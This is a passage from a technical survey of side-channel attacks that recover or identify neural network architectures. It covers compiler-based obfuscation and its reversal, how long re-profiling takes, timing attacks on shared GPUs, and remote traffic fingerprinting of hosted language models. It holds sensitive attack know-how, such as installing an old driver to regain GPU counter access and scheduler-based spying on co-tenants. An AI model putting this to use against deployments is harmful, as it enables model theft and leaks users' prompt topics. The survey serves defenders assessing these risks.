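More seriously, Trawicki and colleagues don't report retraining DeepSniffer on tuned networks. Their results show that the attack does worse on kernels it wasn't trained on, but not that those kernels reveal less about the network.

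#### An attacker who uses the same compiler

TVM is free to download, so an attacker can compile known networks and profile them. Li and colleagues did this to test their own defence. They generated 12,000 random networks in two input sizes, compiled and profiled them, and trained predictors in the style of DeepSniffer. They measured the predictors' layer error rate, the number of corrections the predicted layer sequence needs divided by the true number of layers.

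The predictors made at most 1.3 errors per 100 layers on networks they had not trained on when they had running times, memory traffic and cache readings. With only the running time of each operator, they made about 8 to 13 errors per 100 layers for small images and 18 to 30 for larger ones. Compilation had not hidden the architecture from an attacker who had profiled compiled networks on the same GPU. However, the predictors only had to identify the main operators, not the batch normalisation and ReLU that the compiler had fused into them, which made the task somewhat easier.

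Newer attacks target compiled networks. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) states that earlier attacks fail when a compiler has fused the operators, and proposes one designed for such networks. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports attacking compiled networks with high accuracy by monitoring a CPU's cache. Cache Telepathy relied on calls to a shared matrix library, which a network compiled into a standalone program doesn't make. But Mohammadi and colleagues explain in their account of DeepCache that compiler optimisations leave regular patterns that an attacker can exploit.

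#### Changing the schedule for each deployment

Defenders can argue that attackers don't know which compiled version of the network to profile. *Compilation as defense* (2025), an article by Mindgard, a security company with a co-author on the original study, suggests periodically recompiling networks with new schedules so that attackers would have to keep retraining.

Li and colleagues concluded that standard TVM isn't random enough to be an effective defence. When they tuned one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials, AutoTVM produced the same schedule each time. This makes sense because the tool looks for the fastest schedule and the chip hadn't changed. One convolution is a small test, and other operators might vary more, but an attacker with the same GPU and compiler could plausibly reproduce many of the victim's kernels.

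The two studies are compatible. Tuning can give a network different kernels from those DeepSniffer learned, yet produce the same kernels every time. That would defeat an attack trained on the old kernels, but not one trained on kernels tuned the same way.

To get different kernels, the defender has to accept some that are not the fastest, but the slowdown can be small. Li and colleagues tried 100 random changes to the schedules of a convolution, and some caused large errors in their attack's estimate of the number of channels while adding only about 1% to the running time.

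#### Disguising the network itself

NeurObfuscator combines altered schedules with changes to the network that don't change its output. For example, it can split a convolution into two smaller ones and join the results, or add a layer that has no effect. It can also stop the compiler from fusing certain operators. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and modifies the most successful candidates, searches for the set of changes that most hinders an attack within a chosen time limit.

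For ResNet-18 on an RTX 3090, Li and colleagues raised the layer error rate to 2.44, or about 44 errors, while adding 2% to the running time. In a separate test, the attack misidentified a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels as one with 207 and 93, and the layer's running time also rose by 2%.

These attackers had profiled the right GPU and compiler, which makes the test stronger than that of Trawicki and colleagues. But they had trained their predictors only on undisguised networks. The genetic algorithm also optimised its disguises against the same predictors that produced the final scores, so the disguises could exploit weaknesses specific to those predictors. A different attack might do better even without training on disguised networks.

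*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker a copy of the disguising tool. The attacker disguises many known networks, records them running on the same model of GPU as the victim's, and trains a translation model to turn each disguised sequence of layers back into the original. The paper also introduces a more random disguising tool, ReDLock, which chooses the changes to each layer by chance. It produces 20 versions of a network and keeps the one against which an ordinary attack does worst.

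| Average | NeurObfuscator | ReDLock |
|---|---|---|
| Layer error rate, random networks, ordinary attack | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Layer error rate, random networks, after translation | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Layer error rate, four standard networks, ordinary attack | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Layer error rate, four standard networks, after translation | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Running time compared with the original | 1.37 times | 2 times |

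The translation removed about two thirds of the errors on random networks obfuscated with NeurObfuscator, and half on the standard ones. It did not recover every network exactly. An error rate of 0.20 still means two mistakes in a ten-layer network. NeurObfuscator's genetic algorithm seems to make similar choices for similar networks, which the translation model can learn. ReDLock's choices are harder to predict, and the translation recovered much less.

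Randomness therefore helped against an attacker who knew the method, but doubling the running time is a serious drawback for a busy service. Ahmadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker would recover the size of every layer perfectly, so a real attacker would probably do worse against either tool.

*DNN-Alias* (2023) proposes a later defence that makes layers look more alike. Its average layer error rate was 2.5 times NeurObfuscator's, but that comparison used the ordinary attack, not one trained to reverse the obfuscation.

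None of these studies appears to test the simplest version of the idea, which is to compile the same network with randomly varied schedules and attack it with a classifier trained on many such variants. InferNet's success with combined PyTorch and TensorFlow profiles suggests that a classifier can easily learn a few variants, but a random scheduler could produce thousands. Frequent recompilation could also help a patient attacker, who could compare several different recordings of the same hidden network.

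## How much the attacker must measure again on the target device

An attacker whose profiles don't fit the target device can measure the known networks again on a copy of it that runs the same software. This re-profiling removes the need for transfer, but it takes time on the right machine. Unusual hardware protects a deployment from attackers who can't get a copy, and it also hinders those who can if re-profiling takes months rather than an hour.

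The time needed to measure again on the target device depends mostly on what the attack recovers. Identifying a network from a list takes far fewer recordings than reconstructing the network layer by layer.

### Choosing from a list

Anwar and colleagues report that one InferNet profile takes 45 to 120 seconds to record. Their main dataset, with 20 profiles of each of 60 networks, took more than 20 hours to record. They then trained the classifiers on fewer profiles per network and tested them on versions of the networks with a different final layer. For five of the seven classifiers, training on one profile per network worked as well as training on 20. Repeated runs gave nearly identical profiles.

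Recording one profile for each of the 60 networks should take about an hour, but Anwar and colleagues report less than 30 minutes. They put the saving at 97.5%, whereas recording one twentieth of the profiles should save 95% of the time. Their figure can't be right, because even at 45 seconds each, 60 profiles take 45 minutes, and at 120 seconds they take two hours. The mistake matters little in practice, since an attacker could still finish in a morning.

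Running the networks takes very little of this time. In the GoogLeNet profile, ten inferences kept the T4 busy for about 0.04 seconds. Most of the rest is probably spent starting the software and loading the network, so a faster GPU would hardly shorten the job.

One profile per network may not always be enough. The classifiers used 25 kernel measurements that Anwar and colleagues had already selected using the larger dataset. An attacker could reuse that selection on a card that runs the same kernels, but a newer generation of cards would probably require a new selection, based on fewer recordings. Profiles from a busy shared server may also vary more than the ones in this experiment.

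### Reconstructing layer by layer

An attack that reconstructs a network needs examples of many kinds and sizes of layer. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* used 500 networks to train its magnetic-sensor attack, with between 4 and 512 steps each and 70,933 in all. Some were variants of VGG and ResNet, and the rest were random. The attacker doesn't need to train these networks before recording them, because the attack only has to learn what each layer's signal looks like.

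Labelling the recordings is also automatic, because the framework's profiler logs when each step starts and ends. The researchers ran a short burst of heavy computation before each inference, which produced a spike that they used to align the log with the sensor's readings.

For DeepTheft, Gao and colleagues recorded 10,000 architectures at five image sizes each, which gave 50,000 training recordings. When they trained the attack on only 500 of those architectures, chosen at random, its structure accuracy fell from 99.75% to 96.23%.

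500 architectures are enough for a useful attack, but the larger dataset makes exact recovery much more likely. For 50-layer networks, 96.23% accuracy would mean about two mistakes per network, while 99.75% would mean about one mistake in every eight networks.

A better estimation method can also reduce the amount of data the attacker needs. Gao and colleagues compared two ways to estimate the number of filters in a convolutional layer. The direct method predicts the number from the signal. The indirect method predicts how much arithmetic the layer does, then calculates the number of filters from this and the layer's other dimensions. For example, suppose the attacker estimates from the signal that a layer does 115.6 million multiplications for one image, and the layer has 64 input channels, 3 × 3 filters and a 56 × 56 output. Each filter accounts for 64 × 9 × 56 × 56, or about 1.8 million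 multiplications, so the layer must have 64 filters.

| Training recordings | F1 score, direct method | F1 score, indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| 2,500 | 72.5% | 97.1% |

The F1 score combines how often the attack misses a value with how often it wrongly reports one. With a twentieth of the data, the direct method's score fell by about 21 percentage points and the indirect method's by less than two.

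When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the processor's clock frequency as the signal, 55,760 recordings took two weeks, or about 22 seconds each.

Training the classifier takes time too, but the attacker can do that on any computer. With 500 networks, DeepTheft's main classifier took half a minute per pass through the data, so a hundred passes would take 50 minutes. The magnetic-sensor attack's classifier took about 13 minutes per pass, so a hundred would take 22 hours.

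### Estimating the total

A rough formula for the recording time is:

recording time = C × S × D × R × t

C is the number of candidate or training networks, S the number of software versions, D the number of devices, R the number of recordings of each network on each combination of device and software, and t the time per recording.

| Case | C | S | D | R | t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
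| List of 60, known backend | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 s | 1 hour |
| List of 60, 20 possible backends | 60 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 60 s | 20 hours |
| Reconstruction, known backend | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 22 s | 13 days |
| Reconstruction, 12 possible backends | 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 22 s | 153 days |
| Reconstruction with less data, 12 possible backends | 500 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 22 s | 8 days |

An attacker who knows the victim's GPU and software needs about an hour of measurement. One who has narrowed the backend down to five GPUs and four software versions has 20 possible backends to measure, which takes about 20 hours. Anwar and colleagues spent roughly that long on one GPU, with 20 profiles per network. They successfully trained a classifier on two frameworks at once, but nobody appears to have tried training one on 20 backends.

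In the large case, an attacker who wants DeepTheft's full accuracy on every backend would need 153 days of recording if they measured one device at a time. Recording on four devices at once would cut this to 38 days. Measuring one device at a time but using 500 architectures would take eight days in total, though the attack would make more mistakes.

S is easy to underestimate because anything that makes the backend run different kernels counts as another version, including a change of numerical precision or compiler. The magnetic-sensor researchers treat the software version as part of the GPU's specification because an upgrade can change the signal. R also grows if the attacker has to cover several batch or input sizes. The formula leaves out the work of obtaining and setting up the machines.

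It also leaves out the time spent recording the victim network, which is usually short. InferNet takes less than a minute to profile the victim and identify its architecture, and DeepTheft can work from a single recording. A few more recordings help on a noisy machine. When a web server ran alongside the victim, DeepTheft's structure accuracy fell from 98.13% to 94.77%. Gao and colleagues then recorded each network three times and took a majority vote, which raised the accuracy to 96.91%.

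### Ways to measure less

An attacker can try to avoid full re-profiling in four ways, which need different kinds of access.

| Method | What the attacker records on the target or a copy | Tested on model extraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool many devices in advance | Only the hidden network | Yes |
| Fine-tune an existing attack | A few known networks, with labels | Yes |
| Rescale from reference networks | The runtimes of a few known networks | No, on architecture search |
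| Adapt with unlabelled recordings | Many recordings of the hidden computation | No, on encryption |

#### Pooling many devices

An attacker who doesn't know the target device can profile many devices beforehand and train one classifier on all of them. This works best if those devices include the same model as the target device or a closely related one. In the magnetic-sensor study, pooling helped far less when the target belonged to an older generation than the other cards.

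Pooling increases D and S in the formula and doesn't reduce the total number of recordings, but the attacker can do the work before choosing a victim and reuse it against many. It therefore suits someone who plans to attack many deployments better than someone who plans to attack only one.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* also suggests training a separate classifier for each GPU model and running the victim's signal through all of them. The attacker would then need to tell which reconstruction is right. They might check whether each layer's output is the right size for the next layer's input, although the researchers don't test this.

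The encryption attack in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* trains on traces pooled from many probe positions instead of many devices. This took a lot of data. Each of the two laboratories recorded traces at a grid of 242 positions, and Munich's training set alone had 12.8 million traces.

#### Fine-tuning on a few known networks

The best evidence that re-profiling can take few measurements comes from DeepTheft. After its accuracy fell on a laptop processor, Gao and colleagues recorded 100 known architectures on the laptop at five image sizes. They then fine-tuned the existing classifiers on those 500 recordings instead of training new ones.

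| Training data | Tested on | Structure accuracy | Mistakes per 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 architectures on the Xeon | Xeon | 99.75% | 0.1 |
| 500 architectures on the Xeon | Xeon | 96.23% | 1.9 |
| 10,000 on the Xeon | Laptop | 59.83% | 20.1 |
| 10,000 on the Xeon, then 100 on the laptop | Laptop | 97.55% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning recovered about 94% of the lost structure accuracy using 1% of the original number of recordings. At 22 seconds each, 500 recordings take about three hours, though the older laptop processor may have been slower.

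The attack fine-tuned on 100 architectures from the laptop's processor did slightly better than the attack trained from scratch on 500 architectures from the Xeon. This suggests that the Xeon recordings were still useful on the laptop, but the two tests may have used different networks. Training a new attack on the 100 laptop architectures alone would be a clearer test, but Gao and colleagues don't report one.

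If fine-tuning works as well on other devices, an attacker in the large case could spend 13 days on the first backend and three hours on each of the other 11, or about two weeks in total instead of five months. But the fine-tuning result comes from one pair of Intel processors and an attack that measures energy use. A different GPU, with different kernels, might require more data.

The attacker still needs a copy of the target on which to run and label known networks, but only for a few hours.

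#### Rescaling from reference networks

Engineers who design networks for phones face a similar problem. In neural architecture search, a program looks through thousands of possible networks for ones that are accurate and fast on a particular device. This requires knowing how long each network would take to run on that device.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, put the time for one runtime measurement at about 20 seconds, so measuring 5,000 networks takes more than 27 hours. They cite a more detailed prediction method that needed 1 to 4.4 days of measurements per device, with slower devices taking longer.

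Their solution is to measure thoroughly on one device and reuse the results for other devices on which the networks rank in nearly the same order. They measure how similar the rankings are with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks rank identically on two devices and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Across 10,000 variants of MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, the correlation between running times on any two of four Android tablets was above 0.98. Among four NVIDIA GPUs, including the T4, it was mostly around 0.9 or higher. It was only 0.78 between a Samsung tablet and a desktop CPU, and 0.72 between the same tablet and the T4. Lu and colleagues found that 30 to 50 networks were enough to estimate the correlation, and measuring them would take 10 to 17 minutes.

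A rank correlation of 0.9 is good enough for architecture search because the estimates of each network's accuracy are about equally rough, but it is less reassuring for an attacker. If runtimes roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one pair of networks in seven swaps order between the two devices at a correlation of 0.9, and almost one in four at 0.72.

MobileNet-V2 variants are very similar to one another. Lu and colleagues looked at public results for 22 models that vary more, run on the top 100 smartphones, and found that just over half of the pairs of phones had correlations above 0.9. An attacker's candidate set may be more like these 22 models.

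Even if networks rank in the same order by runtime on both devices, the attacker needs the runtimes of some known networks on the target to see where a hidden network falls in that order. Suppose three known networks take 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds on the profiling device and 6, 9 and 25 on the target. A hidden network that takes 15 milliseconds on the target falls between the second and third. If the order is the same on both devices, it would take between 20 and 40 milliseconds on the profiling device, so the attacker can rule out every candidate whose runtime there is outside that range.

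##### Correcting each operator separately

When the order differs too much, Lu and colleagues adjust the old measurements operator by operator:

predicted runtime on the target = Σ (α + bₖ) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the time operator k takes on the profiling device, α is a conversion factor for the whole device, and bₖ is a correction for that operator. They time a few networks on the target and choose the α and corrections that best fit those times. The fit penalizes large corrections, so most stay at or near zero.

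Suppose a network spends 30 milliseconds on convolution and 10 on normalisation, and the target runs convolution twice as fast and normalisation four times as fast. With α = 0.5 and a correction of −0.25 for normalisation, the predicted runtime is 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 milliseconds. A single factor of 0.5 for both operations would give 20.

The attacker can find both speed-ups from total runtimes alone, but only by timing networks with different mixtures of operators. A second network with 10 milliseconds of convolution and 30 of normalisation would take 12.5 on the target, and only one pair of speed-ups fits both results. A network with 60 and 20 would take 35, twice as long as the first, and would add no information. *On Latency Predictors for Neural Architecture Search* (2024) similarly warns that a predictor may learn too little from sample networks with similar computational characteristics.

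In the MobileNet-V2 tests, the formula corrected 189 operator times. Lu and colleagues fitted it with 60 networks and used another 20 to set the strength of the penalty. For two desktop CPUs, 30 networks for fitting and 20 for the penalty were enough. The rank correlation rose from below 0.8 to around 0.9 or higher, and the measurements took 17 to 27 minutes per device.

Rescaling wouldn't save an attacker much measurement with a list of 60 candidates. Fifty to 80 reference networks are about as many as the whole list, so the attacker might as well measure every candidate and avoid the prediction error. Rescaling makes more sense with thousands of candidates, or when the attacker can run only a few known networks on the target.

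##### Learning to adapt from very few measurements

Other predictors, such as *HELP* (2021), need less data from each new device because they first train on many others. *HELP*'s training takes 18 to 25 hours, and collecting the data takes longer. Lu and colleagues report that the method used up to 18 devices, with 900 or 4,000 runtimes from each. At 20 seconds per measurement, collecting data from 18 devices would take between 90 and 400 hours. *HELP* reports cutting the total time for a search on one GPU by a factor of 2,140, but this excludes the initial training, which users do only once.

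*Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2026) applies a similar method to language models on small devices. It uses a few measured runs on the target to correct a predictor trained elsewhere, for example by retraining some of its layers or adjusting its output. According to the paper, these measurements are needed because schedulers, memory systems, temperature and software can change runtimes even for the same model and prompt.

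All of these methods predict the runtime of a known network. An attacker would have to work backwards, predicting a runtime for every candidate and choosing the one closest to the hidden network's runtime. None of the four papers tests this, and small errors would matter more than they do in architecture search. On the Samsung tablet, the predictor that Lu and colleagues built from the tablet's own measurements had a typical error of 2.88 milliseconds. One of their example networks takes 71 milliseconds there, so the error is about 4% of its runtime. Candidates whose runtimes differ by less than that would be hard to tell apart, even without a change of device.

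However, the attacker needs only the total runtimes of known networks on the target device or a copy of it, and does not need kernel names or a profiling tool. If a service runs public models on the same machines as the hidden one, a customer might be able to time the public ones.

#### Adapting with unlabelled recordings

An attacker who can't run known networks on the target device or a copy of it may still be able to record the hidden network as it runs. These recordings are unlabeled because the attacker doesn't know which network produced them. Domain adaptation is meant to make use of them by making recordings from the attacker's own device and the target statistically similar.

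Side-channel researchers first used the technique in attacks on encryption. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned a trained classifier on the original labelled traces and unlabelled traces from the target, while reducing a measure of the difference between the two sets. In another study, simply scaling the traces to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one made attacks between copies of a 16-bit microcontroller considerably more effective.

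These methods suit encryption because the chip processes many different inputs. The traces from both devices then cover much the same range of internal values, so a consistent difference between the two sets of traces probably comes from the hardware.

Recordings of one hidden network don't have this variety, so an attacker can't use them to find the target's average runtime across the candidates, which they would need to rescale the two devices separately. Domain adaptation could work better if the target ran many hidden networks, the attacker could record them all, and the mix of networks was similar to the candidates.

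Layer-by-layer attacks may have better prospects because even one network contains many examples: the training networks in the magnetic-sensor study averaged about 142 steps each. An attacker might align the signals from those steps without knowing the architecture, though a hidden network with an unusual mixture of layers could still cause errors. None of the neural-network attack studies discussed here tests this.

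In *A Cross-Platform Cache Timing Attack Framework via Deep Learning* (2022), Ding, Zhang and colleagues attacked AES-128 encryption on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, the widest change of hardware in this line of work. Their monitoring program runs alongside the encryption, repeatedly flushes parts of the processor's cache, and uses timing to reveal the pattern of memory accesses. They profile one device, the "teacher", and use what their classifier learned from it to build attacks on the other devices, the "students". They report that this is more effective than attacking without prior knowledge.

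An attacker can carry some timing knowledge from one processor family to another, at least for a standard encryption program, but still needs to run the monitoring program on the victim's machine.

Ding and colleagues also propose recovering the key without profiling. In such attacks, the attacker usually tries every possible value for a small part of the key, labels the traces as if that value were correct, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier can learn the labels produced by the correct value, but the other labels are mostly noise. This works because each guess about the key implies a different internal value for each input. A guess about a network's architecture usually implies the same runtime for every input of the same size, so an attacker can't check it this way.

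## Which deployments a device-dependent attack can reach

An attack that works on only one kind of machine is still a threat if the attacker can use the same kind of machine as the victim. To judge a deployment, a defender can ask whether an attacker could find out which backend runs the hidden network, obtain the same backend, and measure the network's timing precisely enough to recognise it. The answers differ greatly between a product that runs a network on its own chip, a GPU that several cloud customers share, and a language model behind a web service.

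### A product the attacker can buy

Companies increasingly run neural networks on their products, which reduces delays and keeps users' data off the internet. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives smart cameras, drones and autonomous vehicles as examples, and points out that this puts a valuable model in the hands of people the company may not be able to trust.

An attacker who owns the product can easily identify its backend by opening the case and reading the markings on the chip. If the product lets its owner run other networks, the attacker can time known networks and the hidden one on the same device, so the attack doesn't have to transfer.

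Many products accept only software signed by the manufacturer, so an attacker can't run their own test programs on them. The attacker can instead buy a development board with the same chip, but has to guess the product's framework, compiler and numerical precision. A wrong guess probably weakens the attack more than the change of board does. The timing attack on USB sticks lost almost nothing when moved between three units, while InferNet's best classifier fell to around 60% when moved between PyTorch and TensorFlow.

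A manufacturer that uses a chip nobody else sells may still be open to attack if outsiders can run networks on it. If a phone maker lets apps do this, for example, an attacker can write an app that times known networks, which produces labelled recordings. The manufacturer is better protected if the software is closed as well, because an attacker could then own many units and still be unable to make these recordings.

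Owners can also measure more finely than anyone else. They can choose the inputs, shut down other programs and repeat the measurement for weeks without anyone noticing. They can attach power or electromagnetic probes, which show individual layers that can't be distinguished from the total time alone.

If the product stores its network in an unencrypted file, anyone who can read the storage can copy the architecture and weights together, which may be easier than a timing attack. Manufacturers should therefore encrypt the file and refuse unsigned software before they address timing. They can then remove monitoring tools that work without administrator rights, like the one Patwari and colleagues used on the Jetson Nano. Compiling the network in an unusual way may also help, though less against an attacker who has the same compiler.

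### A GPU shared with other customers

Cloud providers advertise the GPUs they rent out, so an attacker can rent the same card and record timings for a list of known networks in about an hour. The victim's framework is harder to discover, but the attacker can record timings in several frameworks. The main difficulty is getting a useful signal from someone else's program.

#### Profiler permissions

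Ordinary users of a shared server cannot run InferNet unless the administrator has lifted NVIDIA's restriction on its profiler. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues' study of how GPUs divide their time between programs, reports that NVIDIA introduced the restriction after researchers used the GPU's performance counters to spy on other programs.

The restriction is weaker when each customer has a virtual machine, because the customer usually administers it. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the attackers installed an old driver on their own virtual machine to regain access to the counters. They then used the counters to infer details of networks that another virtual machine was training on the same GPU. A provider that shares GPUs in this way needs to control which drivers its customers can install.

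#### Attacks that need no profiler

Two recent attacks avoid the counters altogether. They need only the right to run an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim.

The attack by Kim and colleagues uses the GPU's scheduler. When two programs share an NVIDIA GPU, they normally take turns. Kim and colleagues found that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds and ends sooner if the program has less to do. Their attack runs a trivial program and records how long it waits, which shows how long the victim's turns are. Different networks produce different patterns of turns.

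In tests on 20 image networks while the victim was training them, the attack achieved an average F1 score of 94.4% across three GPUs from successive generations, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. It worked almost as well when the victim trained on images that the attacker had not used for profiling. But each recording covered a full pass through 4,000 images, so these scores don't measure how well the attack would recognise a network from a few brief inferences.

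Kim and colleagues set up the attack separately for each of three GPUs, so they replicated it rather than transferring it from one GPU to another. The longest possible turn was the same on all three, but the attacker's program had to run a different number of steps on each to last the right time.

The choice of clock also depends on the GPU's generation. Earlier attacks used the GPU's own clock or a program that counts continuously. On Ada Lovelace GPUs such as the RTX 4090, both stop while another program is using the GPU, so they leave out the wait that this attack needs to measure. Kim and colleagues instead used a timing function in NVIDIA's software that includes the wait.

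Motta's TEXAS attack measures contention instead. Its spy programs repeat certain memory operations and record how much the victim slows them down. Those delays depend on the hardware, so the attacker needs access to a GPU of the same model as the victim's.

TEXAS is much better at recognising broad types of network than at inferring their design. Motta also used the delays to estimate the number of convolutional layers. For DenseNet-121, which has 120, the estimate was off by 27.9 on average. That is too imprecise for reconstructing a network, though it might help to rule out much smaller ones.

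Other customers' programs make both kinds of measurement less reliable. Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three background programs on the RTX 4090. When the number was the same during profiling and the attack, the F1 score averaged 85.9%. When they profiled with one background program and attacked with three, the score fell to 50.2%. An attacker can reduce this problem by checking how busy the GPU is and choosing a profile recorded under a similar load.

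#### Keeping customers apart

A customer who rents a whole GPU shares it with nobody, so neither attack can reach them. If customers have to share, the provider can use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a data-centre GPU into partitions with their own processors and memory. Kim and colleagues expect this feature to block their attack, as long as the attacker can't run programs in the victim's partition. Motta is more cautious and cites research showing that the partitions still share a cache for memory addresses. The feature is also missing from consumer cards, including all the cards in the two studies.

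NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, a weaker form of separation, lets programs run side by side instead of taking turns. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this removed the waiting between two computing programs. But the programs still share memory hardware, so Motta expects that contention may remain measurable.

Kim and colleagues also suggest giving every program turns of equal length, so their length no longer depends on what the victim is doing. Providers could make the GPU's timing functions less precise, but attackers might find another clock. Motta notes that nobody has yet tested the suggested defences against TEXAS.

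### A language model behind a web service

A customer of a remote language model can't run a program on its GPU. They can measure only how long the answer takes, which is roughly:

response time ≈ s × c + n + ε

Here c is the processing time on the attacker's profiling device, and s scales that time to the target, so s = 0.5 means the target takes half as long. The usual time for data to cross the network is n, and ε is jitter, the random variation in that time.

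An attacker can remove most of n by subtracting the time for a short request from the time for a long one, and most of the effect of ε by timing a long answer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at 7 milliseconds each. If jitter typically shifts the arrival of the first and last tokens by 100 milliseconds each, the measured average time per token will be off by only about 0.14 milliseconds.

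The scaling factor is a harder problem because repeating the measurements doesn't reveal it. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, timed 16 small language models on an RTX 4090. Llama 3 8B took 7.04 milliseconds per token and Gemma 7B took 7.31. If a service used the same GPU, a customer could probably tell the two models apart over the internet from a few long answers. But on a GPU that was 4% slower, Llama 3 would take about 7.3 milliseconds per token, the same as Gemma on the RTX 4090.

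The scaling factor also varies between models. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the same models on the machine's CPU, the times rose from about 3–10 milliseconds per token on the GPU to about 20–140. The slowest model took about three times as long as the fastest on the GPU and about seven times as long on the CPU.

Even on a known GPU, a model's speed doesn't reliably indicate its size. Granite 3 MoE has 3 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token, but it took 7.23 milliseconds, slightly longer than Llama 3, which has 8 billion.

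#### What happens inside the service

Commercial services have several further complications that a single model on an idle GPU doesn't.

A server usually processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and each customer may wait longer for each token when the batch is larger. The time per token therefore depends on how busy the service is. An attacker can measure at quiet times but still won't know the batch size.

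The server may also cache its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 tokens and the server has already processed the first 9,000. Attention compares each token with those before it, so the last 1,000 tokens account for only 19% of the comparisons. Ellis and colleagues' depth attack assumes that the time grows with the square of the prompt's length. If the cache covered this much of every prompt, the estimated depth would be about a fifth of the true depth. The attacker can avoid this by using fresh text each time.

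In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts three tokens per check on average, the same model can produce text almost three times as fast. The speed depends on how predictable the text is, so timing can reveal something about the conversation. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that an eavesdropper can use these timing differences to predict the topic.

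Large models often need several GPUs. If four GPUs split the work of every layer, a layer may take little more than a quarter of the time, and an attacker who assumes a single GPU would infer about a quarter of the actual number of layers. If each GPU instead holds a quarter of the layers, a single request passes through all four in turn and takes about as long as it would on one GPU. A customer can't see which arrangement the provider uses.

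The service may not use GPUs. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia, and chips from Groq and Cerebras as alternatives. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone can rent every known type of hardware suitable for serving models. Renting hardware doesn't help an attacker if the provider uses an unannounced chip, or sends requests for the same model to several types of machine. They also note that marketplaces reselling access to models often obscure which hardware runs the models.

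#### What remote timing can identify

Alhazbi and colleagues tested how well timing patterns persist over a real network by running the 16 small models in Qatar and querying them from Sweden. The data arrived in packets, with an average gap of 57 to 176 milliseconds depending on the model, and the order of the models from fastest to slowest changed. For example, Ministral 8B took 39% longer per token than Llama 2 7B on the original machine, but its packets arrived at shorter intervals.

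This is probably because each packet contained many tokens. If the server was still generating text at its original speed, Ministral's packets held about 13 tokens on average and Llama 2's about 20. The interval between packets then depends on how the software groups tokens as well as on the model's speed. Alhazbi and colleagues concluded that simple timing comparisons are probably impractical over the internet. They instead trained a neural network on 36 features of packet timing and size, and it recognised most of the models well.

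They then applied the method to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, training on about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each.

| What changed after training | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|
| The day | 85% |
| The day and the customer's network | 74% |
| The day and the connection, now through a VPN | 71% |

The second test moved the customer from Qatar to Sweden. These tests change n and ε in the formula but do not deliberately change s. The providers may have moved their models between machines without telling anyone, but Alhazbi and colleagues did not train on one host and test on another. They acknowledge that hardware strongly affects the timing and suggest recalibrating the attack whenever the hardware changes.

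Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) also kept the host unchanged in a larger study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They ran ten open language models on one server with H100 GPUs, sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing.

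Most of that success doesn't depend on timing alone. In a smaller test with one recording per model and prompt, the classifier scored 95.7% with all its features, 87.8% with packet sizes alone and 66.5% with timing features alone. Removing the timing features didn't change the full score, but the remaining features still included the length and spacing of packet bursts.

This attack might transfer to a new GPU better than a pure timing attack would, because packet sizes depend mainly on the text and the server's software, not on the speed of the chip. But when Pouryousef and colleagues changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, the attack's accuracy fell from 93.2% to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Rewording the prompts reduced it to 69.5%.

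The classifier in the study also recognised models by more than their architecture. Two of the ten models share an architecture, Qwen3-14B, but one has extra training in science. The classifier correctly recognised 100% of the recordings from one and 96.7% from the other, probably because the two models write different answers. In most of its mistakes, it confused two models with different architectures.

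In both studies the attacker first uses each model to learn what its traffic looks like. The attacker can train on the service itself, so they don't need a copy of the hardware. An eavesdropper could use such an attack to find out which known model someone else is using. The attack doesn't reveal a design that the provider keeps secret, even if the attacker recognises the model every time.

The depth attack by Ellis and colleagues is meant to recover a secret design, and it allows for a change of host. In its formula, T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α, the constant β comes from the reference models. For the target, the attacker fits a single constant γ in place of β · L, and the depth L is then γ / β. This works only if β is the same for the reference models and the target. The algorithm therefore has a setting for reference models that run on a different platform, with an optional calibration step.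 An attacker could calibrate by timing a public model from the same provider, but only if the provider runs the public and secret models on similar machines.

Other remote attacks target the user rather than the model. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of prompts to 28 language models from packet sizes and timing. A provider has good reason to prevent this even if its model's architecture is public.

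#### Identifying the hardware from the answers

An attacker who doesn't know which chip a service uses may be able to work it out from the model's answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. In a language model, such differences occasionally change a word in the answer.

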